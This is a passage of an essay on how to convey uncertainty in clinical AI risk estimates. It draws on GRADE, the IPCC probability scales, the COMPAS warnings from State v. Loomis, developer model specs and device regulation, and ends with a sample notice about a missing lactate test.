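Suppose reviewers have good studies of death from serious infection, but all of them come from large university hospitals and include few patients over 85. For a 90-year-old in a small rural hospital, the reviewers might lower the certainty rating by one level for indirectness and one for imprecision. An estimate of 30% would stay at 30%, but with low certainty. Readers can see why the rating is low, and the reviewers don't have to invent a probability that rural hospitals are different.

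GRADE ratings are judgements, but different raters reach fairly consistent ones. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) had people rate the same evidence with and without the system. Agreement between raters was about 0.3 without it and about 0.7 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect (*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses*).

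It is less clear that the ratings predict what they are meant to predict. In *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low*, Gartlehner and colleagues (2016) checked whether estimates with higher ratings changed less as new studies appeared. The ratings predicted this only slightly better than chance. But the test compared early estimates with later ones, which can share the same biases, so an estimate could stay stable and still be wrong.

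GRADE has two other limitations for AI risk estimates. It rates a body of evidence about a group, so everyone in the group gets the same rating, including a patient with half of the inputs missing. The rating also partly overlaps with the interval, because imprecision widens the interval and can lower the rating. A doctor who sees a wide interval labelled "low certainty" may count the same imprecision twice.

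### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses one scale for how probable something is and another for how good the evidence is. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe both scales in the panel's 2010 guidance note for authors.

The likelihood scale gives each term a range of probabilities. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90% and "likely" at least 66%. "About as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

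The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust and its agreement as low, medium or high. According to the guidance, readers should not interpret these levels as probabilities. The panel's 2007 report had instead defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, which made the two scales hard to tell apart.

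The man's 17.6% risk is close to the chance of rolling a six with a fair die. Both events are "unlikely" on the likelihood scale, but the percentages alone don't show that confidence would be very high for the die and perhaps low for the man.

The panel's 2021 report used both scales for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a "likely" range of 2.5°C to 4°C, held with high confidence. For sea level, scientists understood ice-sheet collapse too poorly to give a probability. The report stated, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. Planners of a coastal nuclear power station can still use that statement, because they can check whether the site would survive a 2-metre rise.

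### How readers misread the scales

Readers interpret the words in the likelihood scale differently, but it helps to put the numerical range next to the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In a study across 24 countries, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), this brought readers' interpretations closer to the official meaning.

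Keeping the two scales apart is harder, even for the people who write the reports. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts who had been IPCC authors. These experts gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than when it came with "high confidence". The panel defines "likely" as at least 66% in both cases. Weaker evidence does justify a wider range, but if the range already reflects the quality of the evidence, readers who widen it again count the same doubt twice, as with GRADE.

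Readers can also mistake the width of a range for a lack of certainty. A forecaster can be more certain that the temperature will rise by 1°C to 5°C than that it will rise by 2°C to 3°C, because the wider range is more likely to contain the true figure. In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals may be more likely but are perceived to be less certain*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019) report six experiments in which lay people more often associated certainty with narrower ranges. A developer who widens an interval to make it more reliable may therefore make it seem less reliable to readers.

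Intelligence analysts also report confidence separately from probability. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) divides confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. In the paper's first experiment, each part separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. Professionals can therefore use information about the evidence when someone states exactly what is wrong with it. "Low confidence" alone could mean any of the three, and only the third helps a doctor decide whether to wait for a test.

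### Trials of telling readers about evidence quality

*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online trials with 2,140 Americans. Participants saw a graphic about how well eye protection reduces the spread of the virus. Some were told that the quality of the evidence was high, some that it was low, and some were told nothing about its quality.

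Participants who saw a "low" rating trusted the information less than those who saw no rating (by 0.25 standard deviations) and thought eye protection less effective (by 0.19). In one of the two trials, they were also less likely than those who saw a "high" rating to say they would wear eye protection. Participants who saw "high" did not differ significantly from those who saw no rating, so readers given no rating reacted as though the evidence were good.

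A follow-up by the same team, *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making in a public health context* (2022), found the same pattern in three experiments with 6,489 people. Readers told that the quality of the evidence was uncertain reacted much as readers did when told it was low. Giving the reason for a rating didn't change its effect.

These trials are the best evidence that leaving out a rating affects how people judge an estimate. If doctors react in the same way, they will assume that an AI risk estimate without a rating is well supported. But the trials tested lay people on a public health measure, and doctors may be more sceptical to begin with.

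The lower ratings of effectiveness suggest that readers may also discount a risk of death labelled "low certainty". Poor evidence can underestimate an effect as easily as overestimate it, but readers took the label as a reason to expect a smaller effect. A doctor who did the same with the man's 17.6% might think his risk was below the 10% treatment threshold and leave him untreated. If his lactate was high, the doctor would have adjusted the estimate in the wrong direction. Nobody seems to have tested this with risk estimates, but it is a good reason to state whether an estimate is more likely to be too high or too low.

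The reasons in the experiments explained a rating that readers could do nothing about, whereas the critical care staff wanted reasons they could act on, such as a loose sensor. This difference makes the experiments' result about reasons less discouraging.

### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

Courts have also required warnings. In 2013, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report the judge received before sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he couldn't check the scores' accuracy because the formula was secret, and that he had a right to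 an individual sentence.

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Nor may a score be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The court ordered that every report with a COMPAS score list these limits, along with the following cautions:

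- The company treats its method as a trade secret and doesn't disclose how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- Because the scores come from group data, they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
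- Users must keep monitoring such tools and adjusting them as populations change.

ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) led with the warnings the ruling required, while *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published by the tool's developer, equivant, emphasised that judges could continue to use the scores.

The court justified the warnings by arguing that people who don't know a tool's limits are likely to misuse it. It quoted the legal scholar Cecelia Klingele on this point, and expected the warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score.

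But most of the cautions give a judge no way to do that. The one about group data is true of every risk estimate, so it doesn't help a judge tell a reliable score from an unreliable one. The lack of a Wisconsin study is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show whether Loomis's score was too high or too low. The state could have carried out that study and replaced the caution with a measurement. The list also doesn't mention that courts see reoffending only among people they release.

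Figures already existed for the caution about minorities. The court cited ProPublica's analysis of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company disputed the analysis and argued that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both findings can be true when reoffending rates differ between groups. The wording "Some studies have raised questions" omits the size of the difference and the company's reply.

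Wisconsin's corrections department had written a more useful warning. It explained that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failure under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even without any violent offence. A judge who reads this knows what the score is based on and which defendants deserve a closer look, though such a score isn't necessarily wrong. The department also expected staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

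### Whether such warnings change decisions

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's solution in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They showed 50 real cases to 878 Americans who had served on juries. Participants estimated each defendant's chance of reoffending and decided whether to grant bail. The researchers knew who had reoffended within two years.

The warnings changed participants' estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions, and participants became no better at identifying the defendants who had reoffended. Using plainer language or adding that the tool's accuracy was low made essentially no difference. People followed the advice significantly less only when the researchers combined strong graphic warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, and even then they mostly rejected it when it was closer to the truth. The pharmacists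 who saw an AI's uncertainty also rejected more of its good advice.

Judges have more training than these participants and have to defend their decisions in public, so they might respond differently. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, but were systematically lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk. This shows that judges depart from a score when they have a reason of their own, such as a defendant's youth, but not that a general warning gives them such a reason.

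A 2017 comment on the case in the *Harvard Law Review* predicted that the warnings would have little effect. It argued that they don't convey how strong the criticisms are, and that judges can't evaluate the tools themselves and are under pressure to use them. The experiment supports this prediction. Telling people about the tool's low accuracy didn't help either, which weakens the idea that more information would be enough.

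The requirement to give independent reasons may be more effective than the warnings, because a higher court can check whether a judge has complied. But it is easy to satisfy. The judge who sentenced Loomis had already mentioned Loomis's crime and history, and the Supreme Court accepted this as enough.

### What developers and the law require

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how they want their language models to behave, and both cover uncertainty. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision that organises its document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

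The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier is more detailed. Under it, the model should express uncertainty whenever this would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when an error could cause serious harm. The document ranks responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In one example, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should ask for the name of the medication, and it fails if it guesses ibuprofen.

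Under that version, the model should also express its uncertainty in ordinary language, such as "I think" or "it might be", and avoid percentages and intervals unless asked for them. This suits casual questions better than medical ones, because people interpret such phrases so differently. If a doctor asks for a risk of death, the model can still give a percentage and describe in words how well supported it is, much like a GRADE rating. The ranking of answers is harder to apply. An estimate of 17.6% can't be right or wrong for one patient, so the ranking doesn't show which of two estimates is better.

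Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. That suggests the approach to uncertainty changed little, but the revision removed most of the detailed style guidance, and a default against percentages is partly a matter of style.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic includes calibration among its standards of honesty and asks its model, Claude, to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and not to convey more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also warns Claude against treating an unhelpful response as automatically safe, since withholding useful information has downsides too. That warning would count against refusing to give any figure for the man with the infection because his lactate is missing.

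These documents describe goals. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well the models follow it. In Afrasyab's test, which included a model from each company, doctors found nearly half of the replies overconfident.

Legal duties apply mostly to the product as a whole. In the United States, labelling for prescription devices must give doctors the relevant hazards and precautions, and some decision-support software is not regulated as a device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A federal rule that took effect in January 2025 required makers of certified health record software to describe the inputs, limits and validation of the predictive tools they supply, but in December 2025 the government proposed removing this requirement. In the European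 Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires makers of diagnostic and measuring devices to state the limits of their accuracy, and instructions for all devices must include limitations and warnings. The more specific duties in the EU's AI Act don't yet apply to medical devices. None of these provisions requires an interval around one patient's estimate or a notice that an input was missing.

### A message about the missing lactate

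There is no established format for such a notice, so a hospital has to write its own. The one for the man with the infection could read as follows, though the exclusion in its last sentence is invented.

> Of 100 patients with the same recorded features, about 18 die within 30 days. The figure is about 8 if his lactate is normal and about 40 if it is high, but nobody has measured it. The estimate of 18 is probably too high if he wasn't tested because he looked well, and probably too low if he was too ill to wait for the test. A lactate result would put him either clearly above the 10% treatment threshold or slightly below it. This estimate does not apply if he takes drugs that suppress the immune system, because the model's developers had no data on such patients.

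| Element | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate, as a number out of 100 | Tested in another setting | Frequencies helped users rely on a skin cancer model more appropriately |
| The range, from 8 to 40 | Tested on other figures | Ranges around public statistics barely reduced trust, but readers didn't respond to their width |
| What is missing | Untested | Clinicians asked for it in interviews |
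| Which way the error may run | Untested | Readers told only that evidence was "low" quality expected a smaller effect |
| What would change the estimate | Partly tested | It affected security professionals' judgements, and six clinicians liked a prototype that suggested tests |
| When to disregard it | Untested in this form | General warnings about COMPAS didn't change bail decisions |

The range here gives the two estimates the man could have once someone measures his lactate. It isn't a 95% interval, and each estimate has its own sampling error. A 95% interval around the lower estimate could easily cross the 10% threshold. A normal result would then no longer settle the decision, and the developers would have to change the sentence about the threshold.

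The message leaves out a label such as "low certainty". In the trials, that label lowered readers' trust but gave them no guidance on what to do, and here it could make a doctor think the risk is lower when the man may be very ill. The sentence about immune-suppressing drugs avoids the main weakness of the court's cautions because it applies only to some patients, and a doctor can check whether this man is one of them.

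At 100 words, the message is probably too long for a busy ward. A screen could show the first three sentences, and the rest on request, though five of the six clinicians who used Epic's model didn't know it offered an explanation. The exclusion shouldn't depend on a doctor opening the rest of the message. If the hospital's records list the man's drugs, the software can check them and withhold the estimate, giving the reason.
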